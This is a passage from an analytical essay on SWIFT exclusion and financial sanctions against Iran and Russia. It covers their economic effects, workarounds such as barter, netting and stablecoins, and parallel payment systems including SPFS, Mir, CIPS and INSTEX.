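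- Exporters receive less. If S is 0.25, goods worth $100 abroad bring in $75, before taxes and transport.
- Importers pay more. The same S turns a $100 purchase into one of $125.
- The inflow of foreign savings falls by the fraction S, here a quarter.

The first two represent the cut taken by dealers who get payments around the sanctions. As S rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the loss of output grows from about 2 to 14 per cent, and the loss of household welfare from about 6 to 29 per cent. When each channel is switched on alone with S at 0.75, the export channel lowers household welfare by 17.5 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for foreign savings and 4.4 per cent for imports.

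In the model, banking sanctions also work differently from an oil embargo. An embargo weakens the currency, which makes Iran's other exports cheaper abroad, and the extra sales make up for part of the loss. Banking sanctions interfere with this adjustment because exporters of other goods, such as carpets, also need to get paid. The actual record is less clear-cut. Khabbazan and Farzanegan report that Iran's non-oil exports rose by about 25 per cent between 2010 and 2012, although that period starts well before the SWIFT ban.

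The model cannot isolate the effect of losing SWIFT. S is assumed rather than measured, and it would look the same whether the dealer's cut came from a lost SWIFT connection, a closed account in New York or a cautious compliance department in Frankfurt.

Household data also contradict one of its main results. In the simulation, richer households generally lose more, largely because Khabbazan and Farzanegan assume that these households own most of the capital and buy most of the imports. In *Sanctions and Household Welfare*, Haidar and Karimi use Iranian household records and find that poorer households lost 2.3 to 2.8 times as much as wealthier ones, relative to their spending before the sanctions. They attribute the losses to the 2012 SWIFT sanctions, but the oil embargo was also affecting those households at the time.

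### Getting paid without SWIFT

Iranians found other ways to move money, most of them expensive. *A Swift End for the Innocent* (Chenar, 2012), a dispatch published under a pen name a few weeks before the cut-off, describes a father trying to support a son at university abroad. He first used exchange offices with accounts in Canada and Australia, which charged high fees. When those were no longer available after the sanctions on the central bank, he began sending one or two thousand dollars at a time with friends of friends. An electronics importer knew a man with a fast boat who would carry cash to the Emirates overnight, but the money would be lost if the boat sank.

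The state had larger sums to move and used different methods. According to GAO, Iran bartered oil for food, medicine and other goods from India and elsewhere, accepted payment in its customers' own currencies, and may have given some buyers discounts of as much as 10 per cent. The rupees and yuan it earned were hard to spend outside India and China respectively. A banking executive told Chenar that Iran was depositing more and more of its oil revenue in Chinese banks, and complained that it bought "a great deal of junk from China" in return.

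Fardoust puts Iran's official reserves at about $100 billion, and a former US envoy thought Iran could readily use perhaps a tenth of that. After 2018, Iran again relied on China to get around the banking restrictions. In *Saddled with SWIFT*, Azad (2024) judges China's record as a financial partner to be mixed.

Iran also had to trust intermediaries, and some weren't trustworthy. Babak Zanjani, a businessman whom the United States and the EU had blacklisted for helping Iran get around sanctions, was later arrested in Iran for withholding nearly $2 billion of the country's oil revenue. Chenar reports that firms that had once bribed officials to leave them alone were now offering them shares and board seats in return for help with transfers. The workarounds therefore made some well-connected people richer and gave them a reason to favor the sanctions.

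The exclusion worked in the narrow sense that it cut the listed banks off from SWIFT. It did not cut Iran as a country off from international payments, and Iran still sold more than a million barrels of oil a day during the first round of exclusion. Iranians pay one another through a domestic system called Shaparak, which American Banker's *Inside Iran's payments system* traces to the country's isolation, but they still can't make payments on the international system.

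The sanctions package as a whole cost Iran a great deal, and the damage didn't steadily shrink as Iran gained experience. The second round, six years after the first cut-off, did more damage per year. Income per person began to rise after 2020, which Ghodsi and colleagues attribute to higher oil prices and to Iran's success in getting around sanctions while the Biden administration appeared to tolerate its growing oil exports. If they are right, Iran's position improved largely because the United States enforced sanctions less strictly, rather than because Iran found a replacement for SWIFT. A later administration could reverse that improvement by tightening enforcement.

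### Did financial pressure produce the 2015 deal?

The case that exclusion changed Iran's behavior starts with the order of events. Iran had defied the UN Security Council over uranium enrichment since 2006, the harshest sanctions arrived in 2012, and within about three years Iran had accepted limits on enrichment. Iranian negotiators' early demand for access to SWIFT fits this account. Dubowitz collects statements from officials and commentators who credited the financial sanctions, including Senator Mark Warner, who thought in retrospect that the SWIFT measure had been "important and effective". Most of them were on the side that imposed the sanctions, though some had watched the talks closely.

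Khabbazan and Farzanegan suggest a mechanism they call ambitious, in which the government negotiated because banking sanctions hurt the rich most and the rich have the most influence on it. If Haidar and Karimi are right that the poor lost more, this explanation is doubtful. The sanctions might still have put pressure on the government in other ways, for instance by draining its budget or making it fear unrest.

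The other reading gives more weight to politics. Hassan Rouhani became president in mid-2013 and, in Fardoust's account, tried to use a nuclear deal to end Iran's isolation. The other side had also compromised. The Security Council had demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, but the deal required it to give up only some of its nuclear activities. When Washington applied even more pressure from 2018, Iran refused direct talks with the Trump administration and, from 2019, complied less and less with the existing deal. On this reading, economic pressure alone was not enough to produce an agreement, because the greater pressure after 2018 should then have produced one sooner.

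The two readings are partly compatible, since hardship under sanctions may have helped Rouhani win the election. Financial pressure may also have contributed in the first round even though it failed in the second, because the circumstances differed. In 2015 the powers that had imposed the sanctions were negotiating together and could offer to lift them. After 2018 Iran was dealing with a government that had just abandoned the previous agreement, so it had little reason to believe that new concessions would bring lasting relief. Pressure probably helped bring about the deal, but only alongside an Iranian president who wanted one and an offer that Iran found credible. The SWIFT exclusion's share of that pressure is as hard to estimate as its share of the economic damage.

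## Russia's partial exclusion since 2022: what it cut and what it spared

Europe initially cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT in 2022, when about 300 Russian institutions were using the network. By July 2026 it had cut off more than 100, only about half of the Russian banks with international connections.

### Which banks lost access, and when

The first ban took effect on 12 March 2022 and covered VTB, the development bank VEB, Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Bank Rossiya and Sovcombank. The EU left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, which handled payments for gas, because Germany and other members still needed to buy Russian energy. Sberbank lost access on 14 June, along with Credit Bank of Moscow and the agricultural lender Rosselkhozbank, but Gazprombank stayed connected.

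For three months, the ban did not cover Sberbank, the bank that Russian exporters used most. The economists Jiao and Wei find in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade* that Sberbank handled 23 per cent of Russia's export transactions in 2016, about four times VTB's share.

After June 2022 the EU added no more Russian banks for over two and a half years. Then it sped up:

| EU decision | Russian banks added | Running total |
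|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 7 | 7 |
| June 2022 | 3 | 10 |
| February 2025 | 13 | 23 |
| July 2025 | 22 | 45 |
| October 2025 | 5 | 50 |
| April 2026 | 20 | 70 |
| July 2026 | 33 | 103 |
| Proposed, November 2026 | About 60 | About 160 |

Ukrinform's *EU Commission reveals details of 20th sanctions package against Russia* also gives a total of 70 and mentions limited exceptions, such as those for humanitarian work. The latest proposal, reported in Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026), needs the agreement of the member states.

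This slow start let customers of excluded banks move their business to other banks for a while. Alfa-Bank was among the ten busiest banks in Russian trade in 2016. American sanctions blocked dollar payments through it in April 2022, but a company whose own bank had lost SWIFT could still take its euro business there until February 2023, when the EU froze Alfa-Bank's assets. The EU's transaction ban on Alfa-Bank began only on 12 November 2025, according to TASS's *EU imposing ban on transactions with MTS Bank, Alfa-Bank from November 12* (2025).

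The EU has also frozen banks' assets, a separate measure from excluding them from SWIFT. It froze the assets of 94 banks and large financial institutions in July 2026, according to *21st package of sanctions*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Nearly 50 more followed on 16 November. Some banks are on both the asset-freeze and SWIFT lists, so adding the totals would count them twice.

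### What happened to trade

Jiao and Wei have the best evidence on the effects of the first two rounds. They use Russian customs records of individual shipments, bought from a Chinese data vendor. The records for 2016 and 2017 also include the bank behind each transaction. Jiao and Wei identify the main bank that each firm used in 2017 for trade with each country, then follow the trade of each bank's customers from January 2020 to December 2023.

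Suppose two Russian firms import pumps from Germany, one through Sberbank and the other through Alfa-Bank. Export controls on pumps, a weaker rouble and German reluctance to deal with Russia should affect both. If the Sberbank customer's imports fall further after June 2022, the difference is probably due to what happened to Sberbank. The regression makes this comparison for every product, country and month at once:

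ln(trade) = α + δ + β₁(first SWIFT round) + β₂(second SWIFT round) + β₃(Western bank, from March 2022) + error

The α term controls for each bank's usual trade in a product with a country at that time of year, and δ controls for anything that affects all of Russia's trade in that product with that country in that month. The three β terms measure how much worse the customers of the affected banks did than the customers of Russian banks still on SWIFT and of other non-Western banks. For example, a β₂ of −0.457 means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.457), or 36.7 per cent.

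| Change in trade of the affected banks' customers | First SWIFT round | Second SWIFT round | Western banks' withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports from the West | −24.2% | −36.7% | −48.8% |
| Imports from elsewhere | −7.6% | +6.4% | −27.1% |
| Imports, all partners | −16.1% | −17.3% | −40.8% |
| Exports to the West | −18.9% | −17.3% | −22.5% |
| Exports to elsewhere | No clear change | −6.7% | −13.2% |
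| Exports, all partners | −5.4% | −9.2% | −15.4% |

The draft's introduction reports falls of 36.7 per cent in imports and 17.3 per cent in exports for the second round. These figures cover only trade with the West, though the introduction does not make that clear. Across all partners, the falls were about half as large.

The biggest losses came from Western banks' withdrawal from Russia, which no government had generally required. In March 2022, Citi, Deutsche Bank and other Western banks announced that they would wind down their Russian business. These banks had handled 47 per cent of Russia's import transactions in 2016, and Citi alone handled more than any Russian bank. Some didn't really leave. J.P. Morgan, for example, announced an exit, but its assets in Russia more than quadrupled between 2021 and 2023. Imports fell by about 42 per cent among customers of the Western banks that shrank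 relative to the Russian banking sector, compared with 11 per cent among customers of those that grew relative to it. This difference makes it more likely that the withdrawal itself caused the losses.

Most of the damage from the SWIFT bans came from firms that stopped trading. After the second round, the number of firms importing from the West through the affected banks fell by 29 per cent, but firms that carried on importing bought only slightly less than before. This may be because finding a new bank is a fixed cost that only large importers can absorb. Nearly 90 per cent of firms used only one bank for their trade with a given country.

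The bans also overlapped with export controls. When Jiao and Wei exclude goods that Europe or America had restricted, the effect on imports from the West shrinks from 24 to about 11 per cent for the first round of bans, but only from 37 to 32 per cent for the second. In a separate regression, joint European and American export controls cut imports from the West by about a third but raised imports from other countries by a similar proportion. Export controls mostly sent Russian buyers to other countries, whereas the banking measures could also make it harder to pay the new suppliers.

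### What the estimates leave out

The method compares some Russian firms with others, so it doesn't measure what Russia as a whole lost. Exports to India by customers of the second-round banks fell by 61 per cent relative to other firms' exports, yet India's share of all Russian exports rose sharply in those years. Much of the business may have moved to firms with other banks. Adding up the draft's dollar figures for each trading partner gives about $66 billion a year in lost imports, $40 billion of it from the Western banks' withdrawal, but this treats every relative loss as a national one. Some of the dollar figures for exports also differ in sign from the percentages they are based on.

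The estimates also can't isolate the effect of losing SWIFT, because they capture everything that happened to a bank from a given date, and the banks that lost SWIFT faced other sanctions too. Jiao and Wei found that trade by Sberbank's customers began to fall before the bank lost SWIFT access in June 2022, and suggest that firms expected the ban. But the United States had frozen Sberbank's assets in April, which could equally explain the early fall.

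Another limitation is the age of the bank records. About 9 per cent of firms changed their main bank for a given country between early 2016 and early 2017. At that rate, more than a third would have changed by 2022, and the study would assign them to the wrong bank. Errors like this usually make an effect look smaller than it is. The records also have poor coverage of trade with Russia's partners in the Eurasian Economic Union, such as Kazakhstan, and shipping goods through those countries was one way around sanctions.

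### Damage to banks that nobody had sanctioned

Jiao and Wei's comparison would work best if unsanctioned banks had carried on as normal, but they didn't. A study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago examines the links between banks and their correspondents from 2021 to 2025. It covers sanctioned banks in several countries, most of which are Russian banks.

The sanctioned banks lost most of their correspondent links. Among those that reported any correspondent, the share with one for dollars fell from 87 to 28 per cent, for euros from 85 to 22 per cent and for pounds from 53 to 9 per cent. Banks that could still reach the dollar system typically had to send payments to their main trading partners through about a third more banks, each of which adds checks, fees and delay.

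Unsanctioned banks in Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar also lost dollar, euro and pound connections, even though they could have gained by taking over the sanctioned banks' customers and expanding their own dollar business. Foreign banks pulled back from each country as a whole, probably because they feared penalties, expected further sanctions or didn't think the compliance work was worth the money. If so, Jiao and Wei compared badly hurt banks with less badly hurt ones, so their figures understate the damage. The bias in the Indian example runs in the opposite direction, and it's hard to say which is larger.

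The unsanctioned banks turned to the yuan more than their countries' growing trade with China would explain. In 2021, the dollar or the euro offered Belarusian banks the shortest route to more than 80 per cent of foreign institutions, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025, the dollar and the euro together offered less than half of the shortest routes, while the yuan offered about 20 per cent, more than the dollar alone.

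This is evidence that exclusion speeds migration, but only in heavily sanctioned countries. Elsewhere, the yuan's share of shortest routes rose by about one percentage point. Banks in other developing countries had seen what happened to Russia and mostly kept their dollar links.

The study maps connections but doesn't measure how much money moves through them. Russian banks with discreet partners in Central Asia also have good reason not to report them, so the fall in links may look somewhat steeper than it was.

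### New partners, currencies and routes

By Jiao and Wei's count, China supplied about 20 per cent of Russia's imports in 2019 and about half in 2023, while the EU's share fell from over 35 per cent to under 20. The EU's share of Russia's exports fell from about 40 per cent to under 20, and China's rose to about 30. India became a major buyer, and Turkey gained share in both imports and exports.

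Switching to non-Western suppliers worked better in some countries than in others. After the second SWIFT round, imports from China by the affected banks' customers rose by about 9 per cent relative to other firms, and their imports from Turkey hardly changed. But imports from smaller non-Western partners, outside China, India, Turkey and the former Soviet states, had fallen by 35 per cent after the first round and fell by another 15 per cent after the second. A likely reason is that those countries had fewer ways to get paid without Western banks.

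Jiao and Wei find that invoicing in yuan and other non-Western currencies weakened the sanctions' effect on trade outside the West. More trade in roubles also let some firms avoid Western currencies. Barter, which Iran used for some of its oil, played no significant role. Payments in yuan fit the definition of migration better than most of what Iran did, since a Russian importer who pays a Chinese supplier in yuan no longer needs a dollar account.

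Other methods rely on middlemen. A payment agent in the Emirates or Kyrgyzstan can take a Russian firm's money and pay the foreign supplier in the agent's own name. Netting avoids most cross-border transfers. Suppose a Chinese refinery owes a Russian oil company 100 million yuan, and a Russian retailer owes a Chinese factory the same amount. An intermediary can have the refinery pay the factory and the retailer pay the oil company, so no money crosses the border. It's unclear how much trade Russian firms settle this way.

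Digital tokens are a newer route. One is A7A5, a stablecoin, meaning a token designed to hold a fixed value, in this case one rouble. The EU blacklisted its developer and issuer in October 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *EU unveils sweeping sanctions targeting Russian energy, banks and crypto* (2025). In April 2026 the EU banned dealings with all Russian crypto providers. By July 2026 it was acting against 14 crypto-related platforms in Georgia, Panama, the Emirates, the Marshall Islands, Kyrgyzstan and Belarus, and against the new African links of A7, a related payment network. It had also banned dealings with banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan.

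The list is growing because the EU keeps finding new routes to close, which is a mixed sign. Russian firms evidently still want to reach suppliers who won't take roubles, and will pay middlemen to do it. The ban began with seven banks and one network in Belgium, but to enforce it the EU now has to police companies on several continents.

### The threat to friendly banks

European law binds European companies, so a bank in Shanghai could keep serving Russian customers without breaking it. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order allowing the US Treasury to take away a foreign bank's American accounts, or freeze its assets, if the bank handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that industry to include everyone blocked under its main Russian sanctions programme, among them Sberbank and VTB. Washington had used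 the same kind of threat to isolate Iran.

During 2024, banks in China, Turkey and the Emirates delayed, queried or returned payments from Russian companies, including payments for ordinary civilian goods. China's trade with Russia grew by about 2 per cent that year, down from about a quarter in 2023. The order wasn't the only possible cause of the slowdown, since Chinese carmakers had by then filled most of the gap that Western brands had left.

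China and Turkey hadn't joined the sanctions, and a payment in yuan doesn't have to go through an American bank. The threat still worked because Chinese and Turkish banks need dollar accounts for their other business. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, 90 per cent of the banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondents have one for dollars, and ten banks provide 77 per cent of the dollar network's connectivity, measured by how central they are to it. Losing its dollar accounts would cost a large Chinese bank far more than losing its Russian customers.

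The study also found that sanctioned banks lost correspondents for yuan and, to a lesser extent, for roubles. It doesn't date these losses closely enough to attribute them to the December order, but they would be expected if banks outside the West feared Washington. Jiao and Wei found that trade with China held up, but their records end in the month of the order, so that finding describes the period before this pressure began.

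A Russian importer could therefore have a willing Chinese supplier, yuan to spend and a working payment network, but no bank to make the transfer. Small regional banks with little dollar business had less to lose by handling these payments, and payment agents could hide where the money came from. Using either added cost and delay, but Washington had no easy way to stop the trade completely.

### Denial, cost and leverage

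The bans kept the named banks off SWIFT but did much less to keep Russia out of international payments. Russia was still paying for large imports from China, and the EU's continuing search for payment routes to block is evidence that many remain open. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* therefore goes too far in claiming that sanctions have "effectively cut Russia off from the global financial system".

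Sanctions have harmed Russia's economy, but it has had no slump like Iran's after 2018. According to the European Commission, EU exports to Russia were 66 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2021, and imports were 83 per cent lower. Bans on goods and energy account for much of that fall. The Commission reports that Russia's economy shrank by 0.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, but expects it to grow by 1.3 per cent over the year. War spending and high oil prices have supported the economy, so growth alone doesn't show that the sanctions did little harm.

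Russia was still fighting in Ukraine when the EU proposed its 22nd sanctions package. Anadolu Agency's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026) quotes Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promising more sanctions until Russia shows "genuine intent for lasting peace". By that standard, the first 21 packages hadn't worked as leverage. The EU also wants to leave Russia with less money for weapons, and slower, more expensive payments probably help with that even if the Kremlin never changes its mind.

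Russia had eight years to prepare for its partial exclusion from SWIFT in 2022. The sanctions that followed its annexation of Crimea in 2014 restricted long-term borrowing by five state banks and the export to Russia of some military and oil technology, but not trade payments. With that warning, Russia built its own messaging and card systems, which protected domestic payments. Some European governments cited the messaging system as one reason to doubt that a SWIFT ban would work.

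Russia's preparations did far less for payments abroad. In 2016, two years after the warning, seven of the ten busiest banks in Russia's import trade were foreign, while China's four largest banks together handled less than 0.5 per cent of Russia's import or export transactions. The central bank moved reserves out of dollars, partly into euros, but lost access to the euros too when Europe joined the freeze in 2022. Most of the shift to Chinese suppliers and the yuan came after the cut-off. Two conditions that Russia had not created allowed it to shift quickly. China was willing to trade, and Europe kept buying Russian energy while Russia adjusted.

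## Parallel payment systems: how fast they were built and how much they carry

Several governments have built payment systems that are harder for the US or EU to shut off. These systems do different jobs, so their headline figures aren't directly comparable. Russia's SPFS and Iran's SEPAM carry payment messages between banks, which makes them the closest equivalents to SWIFT. Russia's Mir card network replaces Visa and Mastercard within the country. China's CIPS moves the money itself, clearing and settling payments in yuan. European governments set up INSTEX, a company meant to let firms trade with Iran without sending money across the border.

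| | SPFS | Mir | CIPS | SEPAM | INSTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Bank of Russia | NSPK, a company the Bank of Russia set up | People's Bank of China | Central Bank of Iran | France, Germany and the UK |
| Threat that prompted it | Sanctions and talk of SWIFT exclusion, 2014 | Visa and Mastercard dropping some Russian banks, 2014 | No direct threat; China wanted wider use of the yuan | Exclusion from SWIFT | US sanctions on Iran, 2018 |
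| Launch | 2014, as a test | December 2015 | October 2015 | Unclear; linked to Russia by 2019 | January 2019 |
| Time to working use | About 3 years | 1 to 2 years | About 3 years from the start of building | Unclear | 14 months to its only transaction |
| Participants | 573 institutions (mid-2026) | 493.9 million cards (April 2026) | 194 direct, 1,597 indirect (March 2026) | Unknown | 10 shareholder states |
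| Latest volume | Messages down 11% in 2025 | No separate figure | 180 trillion yuan in 2025; 674 billion a day in May 2026 | Unknown | About €500,000 in total |
| Remaining dependence | Banks still need accounts with each other | Little at home; few outlets abroad | SWIFT carries many of its messages | Banks still need accounts with each other | Avoided dollars, but its users' banks needed them |

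### Quick replacement at home

Russia started work on SPFS in 2014, after the first sanctions over Crimea and the first talk of cutting the country off from SWIFT. According to TASS, the system was fully working in 2017 and was at first only for users inside Russia. By March 2018 it had more than 400 members. At the end of 2024 it had 584, of which 177 were foreign. Its Russian membership was still only about 400, so almost all its net growth after 2018 came from abroad.

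Russian banks joined SPFS faster than they moved their messages to it. In 2020, six years after work on the system began, it carried only about a fifth of Russia's domestic traffic. SWIFT still worked, and SPFS had charged more per message than SWIFT until the central bank slashed its fees in 2018, so a bank could sensibly treat SPFS as a backup.

Mir had a similar start. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several sanctioned Russian banks in March 2014, and Russia founded a national card operator, NSPK, the same year. The government then required banks to pay public-sector wages and state pensions onto Mir cards, which gave it tens of millions of users who hadn't chosen it. BTW Media, citing the central bank, reports 493.9 million cards in April 2026. That is more than three for every person in Russia, so many must be spares, and the total is a poor measure of use.

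The Bank of Russia's annual review, *Итоги работы Банка России за 2025 год* (2026), provides better evidence. Cashless payments made up 74 per cent of Russians' retail spending in 2021, 78 per cent in 2022, the year Visa and Mastercard left, and 88 per cent in 2025. Those figures cover every cashless method, including the QR codes and payment apps that have been taking business from cards. But the share would hardly have risen in 2022 if Russians' cards had stopped working in shops. Even Visa and Mastercard cards that Russian banks had already issued kept working inside the country, because NSPK was processing the payments.

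Russia's central bank has authority over everyone a Russian shopper or bank needs to reach at home. It can set the fees, cover the losses and order them to connect to the domestic payment system, but it has no such power over a bank in Mumbai.

### Why so few foreign banks joined SPFS

The Bank of Russia describes SPFS as a messaging system that institutions can use efficiently if they already have correspondent relations with each other. A foreign bank therefore gains very little from joining unless it has an account at a Russian bank or a Russian bank has an account with it.

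Suppose an Armenian bank was considering joining SPFS at the end of 2024. SPFS would have let it send messages to about 580 institutions, compared with more than 11,500 on SWIFT. The bank would still have needed SWIFT for its customers' payments to Germany or the Emirates, so SPFS would have been an extra cost. It could also have reached most Russian banks through SWIFT, because the EU had cut off only ten by then. SPFS was useful mainly for reaching those ten. They included Sberbank and VTB, Russia's two largest banks, so the gain wasn't trivial for a country that traded heavily with Russia.

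SPFS had 23 foreign banks at the end of 2020 and 52 foreign members in April 2022, just after the first exclusions. By the end of 2023, foreign membership had roughly tripled to 159, according to Interfax (2025). This is the best evidence in the SPFS record that exclusion speeds migration. Growth then slowed, and TASS's *Participants from 24 countries connected to Bank of Russia's Financial Messaging System* reports a total of 177 for 2024, only 18 more than the year before. Membership also doesn't measure use, since a bank that sends one message a month through SPFS counts the same as one that sends thousands.

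Banks then began to face penalties for joining SPFS. In June 2024 the EU banned its banks outside Russia from using the system. In November 2024 the US Treasury warned foreign banks that it might treat joining as a "red flag" and was ready to act more aggressively against those that joined. An Armenian bank now had to weigh access to a few hundred Russian counterparties against the possible loss of its dollar accounts.

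Total membership has fallen since the American warning, from 584 at the end of 2024 to 579 a year later and 573 by the middle of 2026, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). The number of messages grew by 23 per cent in 2024 and fell by 11 per cent in 2025, leaving it about 9 per cent above its 2023 level. The central bank attributes the fall to several large banks temporarily moving their traffic to its own payment system in early 2025. That explanation is plausible, and if it's true, the fall in messages had little to do with foreign users.

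The penalties probably deterred some banks, but the membership figures can't prove it. The newest totals don't separate Russian members from foreign ones, so the members that left could have been small Russian banks that closed or merged. Foreign recruitment had also slowed in 2024, before the American warning. President Biden's threat to foreign banks in December 2023 may have already discouraged some from joining, or SPFS may have run out of banks with enough Russian business to make joining worthwhile.

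Russia evidently thinks that publicity puts its partners at risk. It has hidden the list of SPFS members since April 2022 and later stopped naming the foreign payment providers on a separate central bank register. Interfax (2025) reports that the register had 24 providers at the start of 2022, four a year later and 15 at the start of 2025.

Mir faced the same obstacle abroad. Turkish banks had begun accepting Mir cards, which was convenient for Russian tourists. In September 2022 the US Treasury warned that banks helping Mir expand outside Russia risked sanctions. Within weeks, the Turkish banks that accepted the cards, including three state-owned ones, had stopped doing so.

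Russia's trade has moved away from Western currencies. In 2025, while SPFS was losing members, about 85 per cent of Russian trade settlement was in roubles or the currencies of countries that Moscow calls friendly, and the rouble alone made up more than half of both export and import payments. A firm can pay in roubles or yuan without using SPFS if its bank and the supplier's bank have another way to exchange instructions, so the change of currency is poor evidence that SPFS succeeded.

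### CIPS grew, but mostly for other reasons

China began building CIPS in 2012 and opened it in October 2015. Its main purpose was to make the yuan easier to use abroad. SWIFT signed a cooperation agreement with CIPS in 2016, and CIPS's shareholders include HSBC and Citigroup. Fear of sanctions has since given some countries another reason to join, but Western countries have no general ban on banks joining.

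China Daily reports that CIPS launched with 19 direct participants, which hold accounts in the system, and 176 indirect ones, which go through a direct participant. FXC Intelligence (2026), a payments research firm, counts 194 direct and 1,597 indirect participants at the end of March 2026. About 65 per cent of the indirect participants are now outside mainland China, up from 57 per cent in early 2020. New rules in February 2026 made joining easier by removing the requirement that a foreign direct participant use a bank in mainland China as its custodian, according to China Daily.

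The money passing through CIPS more than doubled in three years and then almost stopped growing:

| Year | Value, trillion yuan | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | |
| 2022 | 97 | +21% |
| 2023 | 123 | +27% |
| 2024 | 175 | +43% |
| 2025 | 180 | +3% |

In March 2026 the daily average jumped to 920.5 billion yuan, about a fifth more than a year earlier. FXC Intelligence links the jump to the war with Iran, which reportedly led buyers in the Middle East to settle more oil in yuan. By May the average had fallen back to 674 billion yuan, slightly below the 2025 average.

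Russian trade is much too small to explain the growth in CIPS from 2022 to 2024, after Russia's exclusion from SWIFT. All of China's trade with Russia in 2024 was worth about $245 billion, roughly 1 per cent of the $24 trillion that went through CIPS. Growth was also fastest in 2024, when Chinese banks were delaying and returning Russian payments. Much of the remaining volume is probably financial business, since CIPS also settles foreigners' purchases of Chinese bonds. Some banks may have joined because they saw what happened to Russia, but we can't tell how many from the totals.

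CIPS still relies on SWIFT to carry the messages for a large proportion of its transactions, according to FXC Intelligence, and a 2022 estimate put the share above 80 per cent. An indirect participant in Nairobi, for example, has to send its instructions to a direct participant, and it is already connected to SWIFT. If it lost SWIFT, it would need another connection before it could use CIPS properly.

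CIPS handled about 36,000 transactions a day in March 2026, whereas SWIFT carries some 53 million messages a day. A single payment can take several messages, and many SWIFT messages concern securities, but no reasonable adjustment for these differences closes the gap. The average CIPS transaction was worth about 25 million yuan, or $3.7 million, so the system mostly moves large sums for a small number of users. The yuan made up less than 3 per cent of the payments that SWIFT tracked in June 2026, compared with 51 per cent for the dollar. SWIFT's figures miss yuan payments that bypass its network, so the yuan's true share is somewhat higher.

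### Iran and Russia connect to each other

Iran's messaging system, SEPAM, mainly serves banks inside the country. Iranian media reported a link between Iranian and Russian banks in 2019, and in January 2023 the two countries signed an agreement to connect SEPAM with Russia's SPFS. The need for a second agreement suggests that the first link carried little business. In November 2024 the countries began linking their card networks, starting with a service that let Iranians withdraw roubles from Russian cash machines. The announcements gave no traffic figures, so they are evidence that the links exist but not that they are heavily used.

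American threats should matter least to Iranian and Russian banks, because many have already lost their dollar accounts. A sanctioned Iranian bank gives up little by joining SPFS, but the network is small, and access to Russian banks is of limited use because the two countries don't trade much with each other. An Iranian exporter who earns roubles also has to find something to buy with them, a problem Iran also had with its Indian rupees.

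### INSTEX: American allies try to build a way round

INSTEX is an unusual test of a parallel payment system because the countries that built it were rich American allies that had not been excluded from SWIFT. They wanted to keep trading with Iran after President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018.

Europe first responded to the new American sanctions on Iran through law. In June 2018, the EU extended a 1996 regulation to cover them. The regulation forbade European companies to comply with certain American sanctions and let them recover damages. In the 1990s, the regulation and a threatened case at the World Trade Organization had helped persuade President Clinton not to enforce similar sanctions. It failed the second time, which Clingendael, a Dutch think tank, attributes to European companies' exposure to the American market. Even the European Investment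 Bank, which the EU owns, needed American investors and wouldn't lend in Iran.

In September 2018 the EU, France, Germany and Britain announced a special trade company to handle payments for Iranian exports, including oil. Erästö (2020), in *European non-proliferation diplomacy in the shadow of secondary sanctions*, explains that the company, INSTEX, was designed to net payments against each other. Suppose a German firm sells €1 million of medicine to an Iranian hospital, and a French grocer buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian farm. INSTEX would have the grocer pay the German firm, and its Iranian counterpart, STFI, would have the hospital pay the farm.

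This only works if trade is roughly balanced. If the grocer buys just €200,000 of pistachios, INSTEX is €800,000 short. Once Europe stopped buying Iranian oil, it sold Iran far more than it bought, so INSTEX had this problem from the start. Buying oil through INSTEX would have solved it, but by the time the three governments founded the company in January 2019, they had narrowed its work, at least initially, to humanitarian goods such as food and medicine.

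American officials accepted INSTEX only for trade in food and medicine, which the United States said it already allowed, and objected when European ministers considered adding oil, according to Washington Examiner's *US warns Europe not to develop barter system to evade Iran sanctions*. In a letter of 7 May 2019, which AJOT reported, a senior US Treasury official warned INSTEX's president that INSTEX could lose access to the American financial system if it went further.

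INSTEX's first transaction, in March 2020, supplied Iran with about €500,000 of medication for blood disorders. A US-approved Swiss channel had already handled about $2.5 million of medicines in a pilot. GTR's *Europe-Iran trade vehicle completes first transaction* quotes John Smith, a former head of the US sanctions office, on why banks still held back. INSTEX checked the Iranian buyers itself, but under US rules a bank couldn't pass on its liability, so it might still have to pay a penalty for INSTEX's mistakes.

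INSTEX never processed a second transaction. Its managers applied for a French banking licence in 2021, but the effort stopped in early 2022. The shareholders, by then ten governments, voted to dissolve the company on 9 March 2023.

FCDO's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023) accuses Iran of blocking every later proposal for political reasons. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, by an early advocate of the idea, puts most of the blame on Europe. It describes junior diplomats who knew little about trade, finance ministries that resisted helping them, and governments that never provided the euros needed to cover the trade imbalance. The two accounts are fairly compatible. Iran had expected oil revenue from the nuclear deal, but Europe offered a way to buy medicine, so Iran had little reason to cooperate.

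In 2019 Bloomberg quoted Emma Ashford of the Cato Institute, who worried that INSTEX had created a framework that other countries could use. Russian firms now offset payments in a similar way, but traders were using the method before INSTEX existed.

The allies behind INSTEX had their own major currency, friendly courts and a strong political reason to succeed, but they couldn't persuade their own banks to take part. A government can decide to risk angering the United States much more easily than it can make a private bank take that risk. INSTEX doesn't prove that allies can't build a way around American sanctions, because these allies spent very little on it and backed away from oil, the one trade that would have made it work.

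### A threat starts the clock

Russia's eight years of warning mattered because neither SPFS nor Mir was ready in 2014. If Europe had cut off Sberbank that year, SPFS would still have been an experiment and Mir would not yet have issued any cards. By 2022 both systems worked throughout Russia.

Europe had much less time to build a payment channel with Iran. SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in November 2018, six months after Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal, and INSTEX took another 16 months to complete one small sale. A government that wants a control to hurt should probably not threaten it for years beforehand, although the threat may be worth making if it could change the target's behaviour by itself.

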